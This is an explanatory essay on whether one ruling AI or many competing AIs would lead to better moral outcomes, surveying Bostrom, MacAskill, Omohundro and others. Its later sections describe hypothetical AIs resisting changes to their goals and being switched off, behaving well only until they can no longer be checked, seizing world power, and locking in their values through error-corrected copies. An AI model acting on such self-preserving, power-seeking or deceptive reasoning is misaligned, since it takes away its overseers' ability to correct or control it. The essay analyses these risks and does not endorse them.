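# One Ruling AI or Many Competing AIs: Which Is More Favourable to Moral Outcomes?

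## What is being compared, and by what standard

Advanced artificial intelligence may change how many independent powers the world contains. If one AI system, or one group of people controlling one, pulled far enough ahead of the rest, it could decide most of what happened afterwards. If no system gained such a lead, a handful of rival AIs, or billions of them, might shape the future by trading, bargaining and fighting among themselves. Writers on the subject call a world with one supreme power a singleton, or a unipolar world, and a world with several a multipolar one.

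People who debate whether one ruling AI or many competing AIs would be morally better disagree both about what would happen and about what would count as good. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) called the choice between one superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) and many such systems "a real dilemma", because interactions among many systems are too hard to predict for anyone to be confident that they would help humans. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) noted that scholars had paid less attention to the case in which many AIs compete and none secures an overwhelming and permanent lead than to the case of a single AI. Interest has grown since, but answers remain scarce. In 2025 the computer scientist David Duvenaud said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible scenario in which human interests still count after the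 arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities). He was quoted in *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute.

### One supreme power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the term "singleton" its present use, defines it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A state that nobody could defeat but that had no say over what happened beyond its borders would not be a singleton. Neither would a government of the whole Earth if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach.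 The universe could hold many singletons at once if they were too far apart to affect each other.

The definition leaves open who or what the agency is. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine strong enough that no other entity could thwart its plans. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, they would together also count as an "agency" in his broad sense. Even a moral code might count, if its followers had to favour one another and if adopting it became worthwhile for everyone else once enough agents had done so.

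A singleton can also contain great variety. Bostrom compares it with a liberal democratic state, in which millions of people pursue their own goals under one set of laws. A ruling machine might be almost undetectable in daily life, guaranteeing only security and a few other background conditions, and it might deliberately increase the diversity of the population under it. Some singletons would be rigid, meddling and unimaginative, like large bureaucracies, but Bostrom argues that the concept doesn't require this. All singletons can solve coordination problems on a global scale, for instance by stopping an arms race that every party would prefer to avoid. They would not necessarily use this ability well. Bostrom says a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, so picturing only a dictatorship or only a benevolent machine prejudges the moral question.

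In the usual account, a single AI reaches this position through recursive self-improvement. It improves its own design, the improved version makes further improvements, and the process runs so fast that competitors cannot catch up. At some point the AI holds what Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the term more strictly, as having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by one's opponents. A singleton could also be a world republic that grew out of treaties, with no leader and no conquest.

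### Several powers, or very many

A multipolar world contains several or very many agents, none of which can overrule all the others. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this debate has taken place, defines it more briefly as a world that no single AI or agent takes over. Under the first definition, one AI may be stronger than any other and still be constrained, because the rest could defeat it together. Beren Millidge said at a December 2025 workshop that there is a big gap between being more powerful than anybody and being more powerful than everybody. In the published talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), he calls the future with one ruling AI "AI monotheism" and the one with many "AI polytheism".

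Polytheism covers two different situations. In one, a small number of AIs hold each other in an uneasy balance, like great powers sharing a continent. In the other, AIs copy themselves until there are perhaps trillions, and no single AI matters much.

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, suits a world with only a few AIs. If there are three of similar strength, one that is considering an attack on another has to work out whether the third would stay neutral, join in, or defend the victim, and the potential victim can change the answer with promises or threats. Each AI knows who the others are, remembers how they behaved last time, and can change the whole outcome with a single decision, so a model of this world has to follow each decision individually.

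That approach fails with trillions of agents, since nobody can keep track of everyone and no single decision changes the whole. Evolutionary models work better here because they track the share of the population that each type of agent makes up. Their central notion is selection, the process by which traits that help an agent survive, grow or be copied become more common. In the simplest model, a type's share of the population, *x*, changes at the rate *x*(*f* − *F*), where *f* is the type's growth rate and *F* is the average growth rate of the population. A type that grows faster than average therefore gains share, and one that grows more slowly loses share even if its numbers go up.

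A small difference in growth rate can leave one type of AI far outnumbering another, even if no agent attacks another or decides that the slower type should go. For example, if two types start from equal numbers and one doubles every ten days while the other doubles every eleven, there will be about ten of the faster type for each of the slower after a year, and about a hundred after two years. Doubling times of this order are not far-fetched for digital minds. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) thought that a population of copyable minds might double in days or less.

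There is no sharp line between the two kinds of model. When one type becomes very common, others benefit more from specialising in countering it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge compares it to coalition politics among a few players, where everyone bands together against whoever is about to win. Real arrangements may also fall anywhere on the range from one to many. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that argues for more attention to worlds with many powers, puts a single AI under one global authority at one end and a diverse network of AIs, humans and hybrids at the other. Its intermediate cases are a few governments with an AI project each, or a broad mix of companies and nonprofits working on shared projects.

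### Where an AI's norms come from

The moral character of any of these worlds depends heavily on the norms its AIs follow. A norm here is a rule of conduct that agents follow, and expect others to follow, out of conviction or fear of sanctions. AIs could acquire their norms in two ways.

They could inherit them from humans, through the text they learn from, through deliberate training, or through law. Current language models already show how much can pass along the first of these routes. Millidge points out that people have spent centuries putting values such as kindness, duty and justice into words in order to teach them to the next generation, so that a system trained on human writing meets these values everywhere and understands them well. An AI's makers do not have to dig them out of the wiring of the human brain. (Understanding a value is of course not the same as acting on it.)

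Norms could also evolve among the AIs themselves, as they did among humans, because following them helps agents or groups to persist. Millidge argues that cooperation is a strong competitive strategy, since a group that works together overpowers individuals who do not, and that much of morality consists of ways to keep people cooperating. Anger, for example, makes people punish cheats, and a rule such as "thou shalt not steal" sums up a long calculation about what tends to happen to thieves.

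An inherited norm and an evolved norm may have the same content. An AI might keep its promises because its makers trained it to, because no one trades with promise-breakers, or for both reasons. But the source of a norm matters when circumstances change. If keeping promises stops being profitable, a norm that depended on profit will disappear, while one that depended on training or law may last, at least as long as the training or law does.

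Alignment is the degree to which an AI's aims match what its makers, or humans generally, want. An AI that fully shares a cruel maker's aims is well aligned in the first sense but badly misaligned in the second. Under a singleton, the moral outcome may depend entirely on the alignment of one system. With many AIs, it depends on how many are aligned, how powerful those are, and whether they stay aligned.

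Lock-in is the fixing of values or institutions so that nobody, inside or outside, can change them. *What is lock-in?* reports a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel on which an AI singleton with stable values has automatically locked those values in. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that the idea of a state nobody *can* leave is too narrow, because rulers might be able to change their minds and simply never do so. MacAskill prefers a definition that Riedel drew up with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, on which lock-in is an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about the long run, leaving a much smaller set of outcomes with any real likelihood. By that definition, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world with the help of superintelligent AI, that might count as lock-in even if the winner's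 form of government kept changing for centuries.

Lock-in does not strictly require a singleton, either. MacAskill describes how two countries could sign a treaty that AIs on both sides enforce indefinitely. Lock-in is also not always bad, since it could make a ban on torture permanent as easily as it could a tyranny.

### Four standards for a good outcome

People who agree on every fact about the future may still disagree on whether it went well. Four standards cover most of what they mean by "went well".

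By the standard of human survival, a future is good if humans survive and live well. Much of the literature on AI risk uses this standard. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) identifies the danger as practically all humans together permanently losing power, whether to one AI system or to many. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein also compare the two kinds of world by their safety for humanity. They suppose that each new AI has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, so a single ruling AI would probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large population of AIs almost certainly would. They tentatively prefer the large population, because a minority of strong allies may be enough to keep humans alive. They concede that long wars among the AIs, with humans as civilian casualties, could reverse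 the result.

Their preference for many AIs depends on the standard, though. Suppose we judge outcomes by how much of the world's resources goes to good ends, and the aligned tenth of the AIs controls a tenth of the resources. Then a one-in-ten chance of all the resources going to good ends is worth the same, on average, as a guaranteed tenth, and having many AIs is no better than having one.

Another standard is continuity, by which a future is good if present human norms persist in it. Many people would want honesty, personal freedom or the rule of law to outlast them, whoever is following those norms by then. But it is hard to say whose norms should persist. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists reasons people give for fearing each kind of world. One is that a multipolar world could lose the chance to lock in Enlightenment values globally, and another is that central control in a unipolar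 world might permanently embed values that large parts of humanity reject. Present norms may also be wrong. Someone who applied this standard three centuries ago would have worked to preserve slavery. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may need new generations whose opinions are not too tightly controlled as they grow up, and he worries that people who can design their successors, including AI successors, will build the morality of the day into them.

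The reflective standard is meant to fix this. Under this standard, a future is good if it is good according to the morality that people would reach after long thought, with better information and arguments than they have now, and with the welfare of AIs counted alongside that of humans. AIs are included because, as Bostrom and many other philosophers hold, it seems to make no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. This standard demands much more than survival. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill distinguishes avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction from making the future better, and devotes a series of essays to the latter. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he claims in one of them that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target, which humanity would have to aim at deliberately.

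The reflective standard also drops the survival standard's assumption that it would be bad in the long run for AIs to displace humanity. As MacAskill observes in his essay on path-dependence, AIs that did so would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. The outcome is bad in the long run only if that civilisation would be worse than the human one. MacAskill suspects that most of his readers would judge it worse, but that judgement needs an argument. The weakness of the reflective standard is that nobody knows what people would conclude on reflection, or whether they would agree.

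Finally, one may care most about avoiding the worst outcomes. A future of immense suffering or endless tyranny can be worse than no future at all. Someone with this priority would choose a safe, mediocre future over a gamble with a 90% chance of paradise and a 10% chance of horror, even if the gamble looked better on average. This standard counts against singletons because when a singleton goes bad, as Bostrom puts it, a whole civilisation goes bad, with no neighbour to flee to or learn from. It also counts against multipolar worlds, since agents in conflict may have reasons to threaten terrible things and carry them out.

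The same world can do very well by one of these standards and very badly by another. Bostrom describes a technologically advanced society, full of structures more intricate and more intelligent than anything that exists today, in which no being's welfare matters morally because nothing is conscious. Suppose this society is also peaceful, and its machines keep their contracts, report honestly, respect each other's property and take their disputes to court. This description is consistent with either one machine ruling or many sharing power.

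This future fails by the standard of human survival, because there are no humans. It does surprisingly well by the standard of continuity, because much of present human law and commercial morality is still in force and is better observed than it ever was among people, although one may object that norms against fraud and theft have no point when there is nobody left to wrong. By the reflective standard, most moral theories would put the value of this world at about zero despite its wealth, because no one is there to enjoy it. Bostrom calls it, in a sense, an uninhabited society. A theory that values knowledge or beauty for their own sake might rate it a little higher. The outcome is entirely acceptable to someone who wants above all to avoid the worst, since a world in which nobody feels anything contains no suffering.

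If the machines were conscious and content but nothing else changed, the world would be no better by the survival standard, but by the reflective standard it might go from worthless to excellent. A visitor might not see the difference, because the same machines would be honouring the same contracts. Anyone who judges by the reflective standard therefore needs to know which systems are conscious, and may not be able to tell from outward behaviour.

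### Why winning proves nothing

Letting AIs compete does not remove the need for a moral standard, because the values that win are not necessarily the better ones. Fitness measures how well something survives and spreads in given surroundings, not whether it deserves to. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills all mammals. The pathogens would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would conclude that their victory was a good thing. He says that few people would openly endorse the argument that winning shows which values are better, but he thinks it quite possible that some have related ideas in the back of their minds, such as deference to the natural order or the belief that might makes right.

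A more respectable version of the thought is what Bostrom calls the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. It holds that the past gives grounds for trusting the process, since evolution has led from single cells to creatures with minds, and human history from small bands to science and long lives. Bostrom doubts this for two reasons. First, the past success may have been luck, and the record cannot rule this out because observers would see an unbroken run of success whether the odds were good or terrible. If life died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose before anyone could wonder about it, anyone who did wonder would be on one of the remaining planets, looking back on such a run. Second, even a trend with deep causes can end when the causes change. Bostrom thinks the evidence supports no confidence either way about whether unguided evolution will end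 badly.

Which AIs are fit also depends partly on a society's rules. If a law allowed AIs to own property, acquisitive AIs would become fitter, and if the next government repealed it, they would become less fit again, but their moral worth would not have changed. It would therefore be odd to judge which values deserve to win by the outcome of the competition, when a society can change that outcome by changing its rules.

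A norm's success in competition does not count against it. If Millidge is right, friendship, affection and a sense of fairness probably exist because of competition. A norm's survival is some evidence that it has been useful to those who follow it. But a norm can benefit its followers while harming everyone else, as loyalty within a criminal gang can, and in a world run by AIs, humans could be among those harmed.

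### The questions in order

Deciding between one ruling AI and many competing AIs requires answering a series of factual questions as well as choosing a standard. The order of the questions matters because some answers make later questions more or less pressing.

The case for a singleton depends on whether its values would be good at the start and whether they would stay good once nobody could correct them. For a multipolar world, the corresponding question is how competition would change the norms that AIs inherit from humans. Carlsmith considered part of this question in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, which examined whether agents with good values have a built-in disadvantage against agents without them. If competition did weaken inherited norms, we would also need to know whether it produces moral norms of its own, and under what conditions.

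Even scrupulously moral AIs might extend their morality only to other AIs. For human survival, it therefore also matters whether the norms among AIs, wherever they came from, would protect creatures much weaker than AIs. The behaviour of today's AI agents in groups gives some early evidence on several of these points. Another question is whether a world of many powers would last. If it were bound to end up under one ruler, the choice would be between different ways of arriving at a singleton.

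## Whether a singleton would have good values and keep them

The first argument for a singleton is that it could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, however well-meaning they are. Bostrom's examples include arms races, which are costly even without war and could end in extinction if the weapons are powerful enough. A race to colonise space could use up the resources the colonists are racing for, as the economist Robin Hanson's model predicts for a world without a singleton. Competition could also push the evolution of minds in a terrible direction, which a singleton could prevent by changing which traits are rewarded.

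The remaining problem is extreme inequality. Bostrom wants to avoid a future in which one state, elite or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or take an enormous share of resources. The reasoning is a little odd, because such a winner might well become a singleton. He argues that a singleton created beforehand could have divided the benefits more fairly, so here he is recommending one way of arriving at a singleton over another.

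None of the four is a reason to want a singleton with bad values. A tyrant who ruled the whole world would also have ended the arms race, but his subjects might still want someone to have the weapons to oppose him.

### What limits the damage when a state goes bad

When a single country goes badly wrong today, other countries limit the harm. Bostrom notes that a state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors, and that others may invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may reach it, and the example of more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. East Germans, for example, could watch West German television. Tens of thousands left when a route through Hungary opened in 1989, and the Berlin Wall came down within months.

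None of these remedies would exist under a singleton, though they are unreliable even where they do exist. North Korea has kept its system for more than seventy years next door to a rich democracy, and foreign interventions have often made bad states worse. But even unreliable remedies matter over long periods. If outside influences gave a tyranny a one per cent chance of ending in any given year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a millennium. A singleton's tyranny could continue indefinitely if nothing inside it took the place of those influences.

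Bostrom adds that some singletons would waste a great deal on extra layers of bureaucracy, and that trying to create one by force while opponents still had significant power could itself be a disaster.

### Three ways for a singleton to begin

How good a singleton's values would be depends largely on how it came to power. If it were an AI that got ahead of its competitors, its values would be whatever its training had produced, which might not be what anyone intended. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that high intelligence does not prevent this. According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and an AI could have a great deal of it while caring only about calculating the decimals of pi.

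Bostrom argues that even if there are moral truths that move everyone who fully grasps them, an AI could be a superb planner and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) traces the danger to AIs simply trying to achieve their goals, not to malice. For example, an AI whose goal is to compute digits of pi would have a reason to get rid of humans, because they take up space it could use for more computers and might switch it off.

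*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that this picture treats an AI as an optimiser with one overriding goal, whereas engineers train real models on texts that express many different human goals and values. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that superintelligent agents, like people, would often want to keep their options open, but denies that this shows they would want it strongly enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

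If the second objection is right, AIs are less likely to seize supreme power, but one that did would be no kinder. The point about training is more encouraging because it suggests that even an accidental ruler might have some human values. But humans have written admiringly about conquest and revenge as well as mercy, so a ruler with a mix of human values could be far better than the pi calculator and still be bad. Its makers could correct it only until it could stop them.

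A person or small group might instead use AI to take power. Seizing a country has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep working, and any of them may refuse. If AIs could do these jobs, a coup leader would need only obedient AIs. *AI-enabled coups* (2025) examines how a small group could seize power this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI, and it rejects the common view that everything depends on alignment. AIs that faithfully did what their makers wanted would make it easier for those makers to stage a coup.

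This singleton would have the values of the plotters, and people willing to overthrow governments to rule the world are probably less kind and humble than most. After the coup, nobody else could correct them. They might not even stay in charge. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that plotters have to trust their AIs to seize power and can't easily use humans to control those AIs while they do it. This would make it very easy for misaligned AIs to take power for themselves, in which case the singleton would have aims that nobody intended.

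People disagree about how bad a future run by one authoritarian state would be. The debate is mostly about China's Communist Party, although a coup could produce the same kind of rule in a democracy. On the hopeful view, life under such rule could be fairly comfortable for most people. Governments police speech largely because they fear losing power, so one that everyone knew to be unbeatable might let people say what they liked and use its machines only to stop violence. Superintelligent planners might also avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that ended in mass famine.

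However, authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when they were secure, and free speech is worth less when it cannot change anything. The more serious worry is that moral change might stop. The movements to end slavery, give women equal rights and take animal suffering seriously all began with minorities who argued for them, whether or not they were free to. A state with an official doctrine and no fear of its subjects might keep that doctrine indefinitely. (The problem is the form of government rather than Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and became a democracy.) Such a future could be quite good by the standard of human survival, but by the reflective standard it might miss most of what was possible. For anyone who wants above all to avoid the worst outcomes, too much would depend on whether the ruler, or a successor, happened to be cruel.

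Finally, governments could negotiate a world authority. Its values would be a compromise among those who took part in the talks, so they would probably reflect more people's interests than a coup leader's values would, but not everyone's. If the members kept some power of their own, they could also correct the authority through votes or courts, or by refusing to cooperate.

Governments may not have enough time to design a constitution for the world. Bostrom observes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he thinks that another catastrophe could speed up the creation of a singleton. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI takes off. To illustrate how little time there might be afterwards, it supposes that the events of the twentieth century had happened ten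 times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

### Why a singleton's aims might never change

Some human institutions have improved with age, but a singleton with bad values might not. The main reason for doubt is the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will tend to protect their own goals "unless explicitly counteracted".

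His favourite example is a robot that cares only about playing chess. Imagine that it expects to play a million games, and that somebody offers to make it care equally about checkers. It might then play half a million games of each. The future robot would be happy with this, but the present robot has to make the decision, and it will resist because the change would mean half a million fewer games of chess. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal, including a good one, so a machine devoted to human happiness would resist someone who wanted to make it devoted to chess.

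The argument applies only to final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake. An intelligent agent will drop a plan or an intermediate goal when it learns of a better one. Bostrom thinks that protecting final goals is in a sense even more basic for an AI than staying alive. If a program can copy itself, no particular copy has to survive, as long as something with its goals does. People also try to protect their goals when they distrust their future selves. A discussion of Bostrom's views from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives the example of smokers who set up incentives and constraints to help them stick to quitting.

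Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to guard its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to one's ends. Someone who loses interest in becoming a pianist makes no mistake by giving up practice, because the practice served an end they no longer have. If the paper is right, an AI that let its goals drift would not be irrational, but AIs might still commonly guard their goals. A system that ranks its options by how well they serve its present goals will rank a change of goals low, whether or not rationality requires it to. Anyone who wanted a regime to last forever could also design its machines to guard their goals.

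Even on Omohundro's view there are exceptions, and many of them depend on other agents. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that a system that has become very poor may accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products, and that a system that has lost a war may prefer altered goals to destruction. Bostrom adds that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify that it has this goal, because nobody would trade with it otherwise. It might also change its goals because others have preferences about them. A singleton will never be poor in this sense or lose a war, and it needs nobody's trust. Only rather special exceptions remain for it. It might want different goals, for instance because one of its current goals is to become compassionate, or it might discard part of a complicated goal because storing that part uses more resources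 than the part is worth.

Human rulers who wanted to keep their goals in force have usually failed, because their memories fade, their officials reinterpret their orders, and they die. Machines could remove most of these obstacles. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a constitution enforced by AGI. It would be as if Americans could bring back Madison and Hamilton to give final rulings on what the Constitution meant, instead of asking the Supreme Court. The AI founders would also never die, and the essay notes that death has always limited how long values and power structures last.

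Copying protects against accidental change. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in most important century lock-in*, suggests that a digital society could be stable for billions of years if it kept several copies of everything important and used them to reverse any alteration. As a rough illustration, suppose that a file stating the singleton's goals has a one in a thousand chance of becoming corrupted in any year. A single copy has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years intact. If the singleton instead keeps eleven copies, compares them every year, and restores any that differ from the majority, an error can take hold only if at least six copies are corrupted in the same year. If the copies fail independently, the chance of this happening even once in a billion years is less than one in two million.

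This argument depends heavily on the assumption that errors in the copies are independent, but a single design flaw or a clever saboteur could affect all eleven at once. Error correction also preserves any original mistakes, since every copy contains them. A singleton would still have to ensure that the new minds it creates share its goals, but if it controls their design and can inspect the results, it can do this far more reliably than parents or schools do now.

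Whether a singleton allows moral progress depends a lot on how its makers specify its goal. A singleton with a fixed list of commandments would resist moral discoveries that conflicted with the list. One that aimed at whatever people would approve of after careful reflection could repeatedly revise its view of what was right without changing its final goal. If Europeans had built both machines in 1700, the first would have protected slavery for as long as the machine lasted, while the second might eventually have concluded that slavery should be abolished. But the second machine would need a correct account of what careful reflection is and whose reflection counts, and if that account were mistaken, it would resist correction just as strongly as the first.

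### Being good without equals

Much decent behaviour among people is also in their own interest. A shopkeeper who cheats loses customers, and a government that breaks treaties finds it hard to sign new ones. These incentives exist only where others can reward or punish. A singleton has nothing to fear from anyone it wrongs, and it can take what it would otherwise have to buy, so it will treat its subjects well only if its own values lead it to. If those values never change, any goodness it has must come from the values it started with.

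This means that an AI's good behaviour before it becomes supreme is little evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Bostrom describes a situation in which the best way for the pi calculator to get its digits is to promote human welfare. It would act morally only until it expected more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating. An AI that still has rivals, or still depends on human engineers, may be in the same situation. This doesn't show that a singleton would be bad. Parents are kind to babies, who cannot retaliate, and many people look after animals that will never repay them.

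One gap in the argument is that a singleton might not be sure it has no equals. Bostrom mentions that a superintelligence could take seriously the possibility that it is living in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence, and it might then behave well in case it was being watched. This offers little hope, because nobody knows what behaviour such a watcher would reward.

The other gap is that rivals of equal power can permanently change an AI's goals. If an AI made promise-keeping a final goal to win its rivals' trust, it would have the same reason to protect that goal as any other, even after the rivals were gone. The rivals would need to check that the change was real and permanent. Goals that last in this way could also be unwelcome. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that adds a desire for retribution to its goals to deter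 attackers. That agent would still want retribution if it went on to rule the world.

### Elections under a singleton

Bostrom points out that a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals. He also suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger of bad government by maintaining different societies in different regions. People could then leave a badly run region for a better one, and reformers could point to successful neighbours. This brings back most of the remedies that limit the damage done by a bad state, but only against a badly run region, because a bad central government could close the borders between regions or make the regions all alike.

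Elections could restrain the centre itself, provided that it obeys the results. Today, presidents who lose elections usually leave office, partly because generals, judges and officials might refuse to help them stay. If an AI did all the enforcing, there would be no such people, and whether the result was obeyed would depend on whether the AI cared about the vote. But an AI whose final goal was to carry out the results of free elections would guard that goal too, which could make a democracy as permanent as a tyranny. The makers of such a singleton would only have to know how to set up a procedure through which people could go on finding out what is right, which is much easier than knowing what is right themselves.

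Voting rules for a singleton would still be hard to design. Letting digital minds vote would allow anyone who can make a million copies of himself to swing an election, while excluding them might leave most of the population without a say. A mistake in the rules would be as hard to correct as a mistake about morality, unless voters could amend the rules, in which case a majority could vote to abolish elections.

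In a world republic without a ruling AI, politicians, courts and member states would still need one another, so they would have prudential reasons to behave decently, as politicians do now. The claim that a singleton's goodness must come wholly from its initial values therefore holds for a single AI or a very tight group of rulers, but it is much weaker for a singleton made up of many people who check each other's power. Even that singleton would have no outsiders to rescue it if the checks failed.

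So a singleton can have elections and diversity, but somebody has to want them at the start. A negotiated authority might well include them, because the negotiating parties would want protection from one another. The leader of a coup would have little reason to include them, and an AI whose goals nobody intended would do so only by luck.

### AIs built for a world that does not react

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) raises a different doubt, about how engineers build AI rather than what they want it to do. It calls the usual approach solipsistic because engineers treat the world as if it stays the same whatever the AI does. They train a model on fixed data and test it on fixed benchmarks, then release it among people, institutions and other AIs, all of which change their behaviour in response.

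The paper gives the example of a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Competing reservation AIs make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to demand that isn't real. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people are unable to eat out, although every AI has done its own job perfectly.

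In the standard mathematical description of an agent's task, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the world moves to state *s*′ if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. This description assumes that the probabilities don't depend on the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions. Once others adapt to the policy, the probabilities become *P*<sub>π</sub>(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which differ from those in the training data. An AI that exploits a regularity in its data more aggressively gives others a stronger incentive to behave differently, so the regularity disappears sooner.

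Trivedi and colleagues conclude that even an AI that is perfectly aligned with its specification can make things worse. They doubt that better prediction would solve the problem, because people react to predictions about themselves, and because open societies require that people be able to contest important decisions that affect them. They define cooperation as the process by which many parties settle on one of several workable arrangements, and argue that an AI has to take part in this process and can't work out the answer alone. They also argue against relying on one well-aligned system to avoid a poorly understood crowd of them, because the single system would still have to deal with a crowd, and nothing would catch the error if its alignment were subtly wrong.

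This position paper bases its argument on known cases and game theory rather than on a test of anything like a superintelligence. It is also not mainly about singletons, since an AI can be solipsistic in the paper's sense and still be one of thousands. But the argument does apply to an AI on its way to supremacy, which has rivals that adapt to it, and to a singleton that leaves its subjects some freedom. If such a singleton paid towns according to how happy their residents said they were, the residents would soon learn to say they were happy even when they weren't.

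But the argument assumes that others can push back. A singleton with enough surveillance and force could stop its subjects from adapting, and its policies would then work as planned. The argument about legitimacy rests on the same assumption. According to the paper, people who regard an arrangement as illegitimate will resist it, evade it or withdraw from it until it collapses. But withdrawal threatens a ruler who needs taxpayers and soldiers much more than one whose machines do all the work. The values of a singleton with such machines would determine whether it let its subjects take part in its decisions or made sure that their reactions didn't matter.

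## Whether competition would wear down the norms AIs start with

A singleton can indefinitely keep a moral norm that slows its growth, because it has no competitors to overtake it. In a world of many AIs, any that uses some of its resources to help others has less left for growth, and AIs that use none this way may gradually replace it. Good norms could therefore disappear from the population even if no individual AI ever gave them up. Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He was writing about the descendants of humans, but nearly every step applies to AIs too.

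### Copying and the return of Malthus

Bostrom notes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks, yet hardly anyone does. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. People evolved a desire for sex and for raising children, but most did not evolve much interest in reproductive success itself. Bostrom expects that this would slowly change if technology and society stood still, because people who want large families leave more descendants. The Hutterites, a religious group opposed to birth control, average nine children per woman.

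Human reproduction is also slow. For both reasons, the world economy has long grown faster than the world's population, so average incomes have risen. This is an exception to the Malthusian condition, in which population grows until each member has barely enough to survive.

Neither limit would apply to minds that can copy themselves. A copy needs no childhood, and even if most AIs did not want to copy themselves, the few that did would soon be the majority. A government that guaranteed every mind a minimum income while allowing unlimited copying would quickly go bankrupt. Settling space would not help for long. Even if a civilisation expanded in all directions at the speed of light, the new resources it reached each year would grow only with the square of time. They would quadruple between year 100 and year 200, while a population that doubled every year would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>.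 Income per mind would fall until further copying became unaffordable.

Poverty of this kind threatens norms because it removes the spare income that AIs need to follow them. An AI with a high income can give away a tenth of what it earns and still prosper, but one at subsistence may be unable to keep running if it gives away that much.

### What might win instead

Bostrom describes two outcomes, both involving uploads, which are computer copies of scanned human brains. In one, which he calls "the mindless outsourcers", uploads start buying mental abilities that they used to exercise themselves. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module, and eventually an executive module that examines its goals and manages its affairs. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking lose out to more efficient ones. The process could end in the peaceful, wealthy and unconscious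 society described earlier. Bostrom accepts that modules might have to fit each other so closely that minds of roughly human size remain the most efficient, but he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this.

In the "all work and no fun" scenario, minds stay conscious but do nothing except repetitive work. Humour, love, sport and conversation vanish because they no longer help anyone survive or multiply. Bostrom uses "eudaemonic" for agents that keep both consciousness and such activities, and other agents outcompete them in both scenarios.

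Bostrom doubts that much play would survive as a form of advertising. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to support it, and people may write poetry partly for similar reasons. But a lot of natural display serves to attract mates, which AIs may not need, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would provide better information with fewer resources. Display can also be worthless in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in north-west America competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

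The same reasoning applies to moral norms as well as enjoyment, since honesty, generosity and care for bystanders can all put an AI at a competitive disadvantage. It applies less strongly to norms that also help an AI compete, as honesty often does by earning it a good reputation.

Bostrom does not claim that either scenario will happen. All his conclusions about what to do are conditional on the bad outcome being the default.

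### Extinction or a shrinking share

Agents can be outcompeted in two senses. They may lose their resources to fitter rivals and die out, or they may survive, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking. Bostrom considers even the second a disaster, because the winners would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. He allows an exception for unconscious robots that owned property, which could be a benefit overall if they added enough to total wealth that eudaemonic agents ended up with more.

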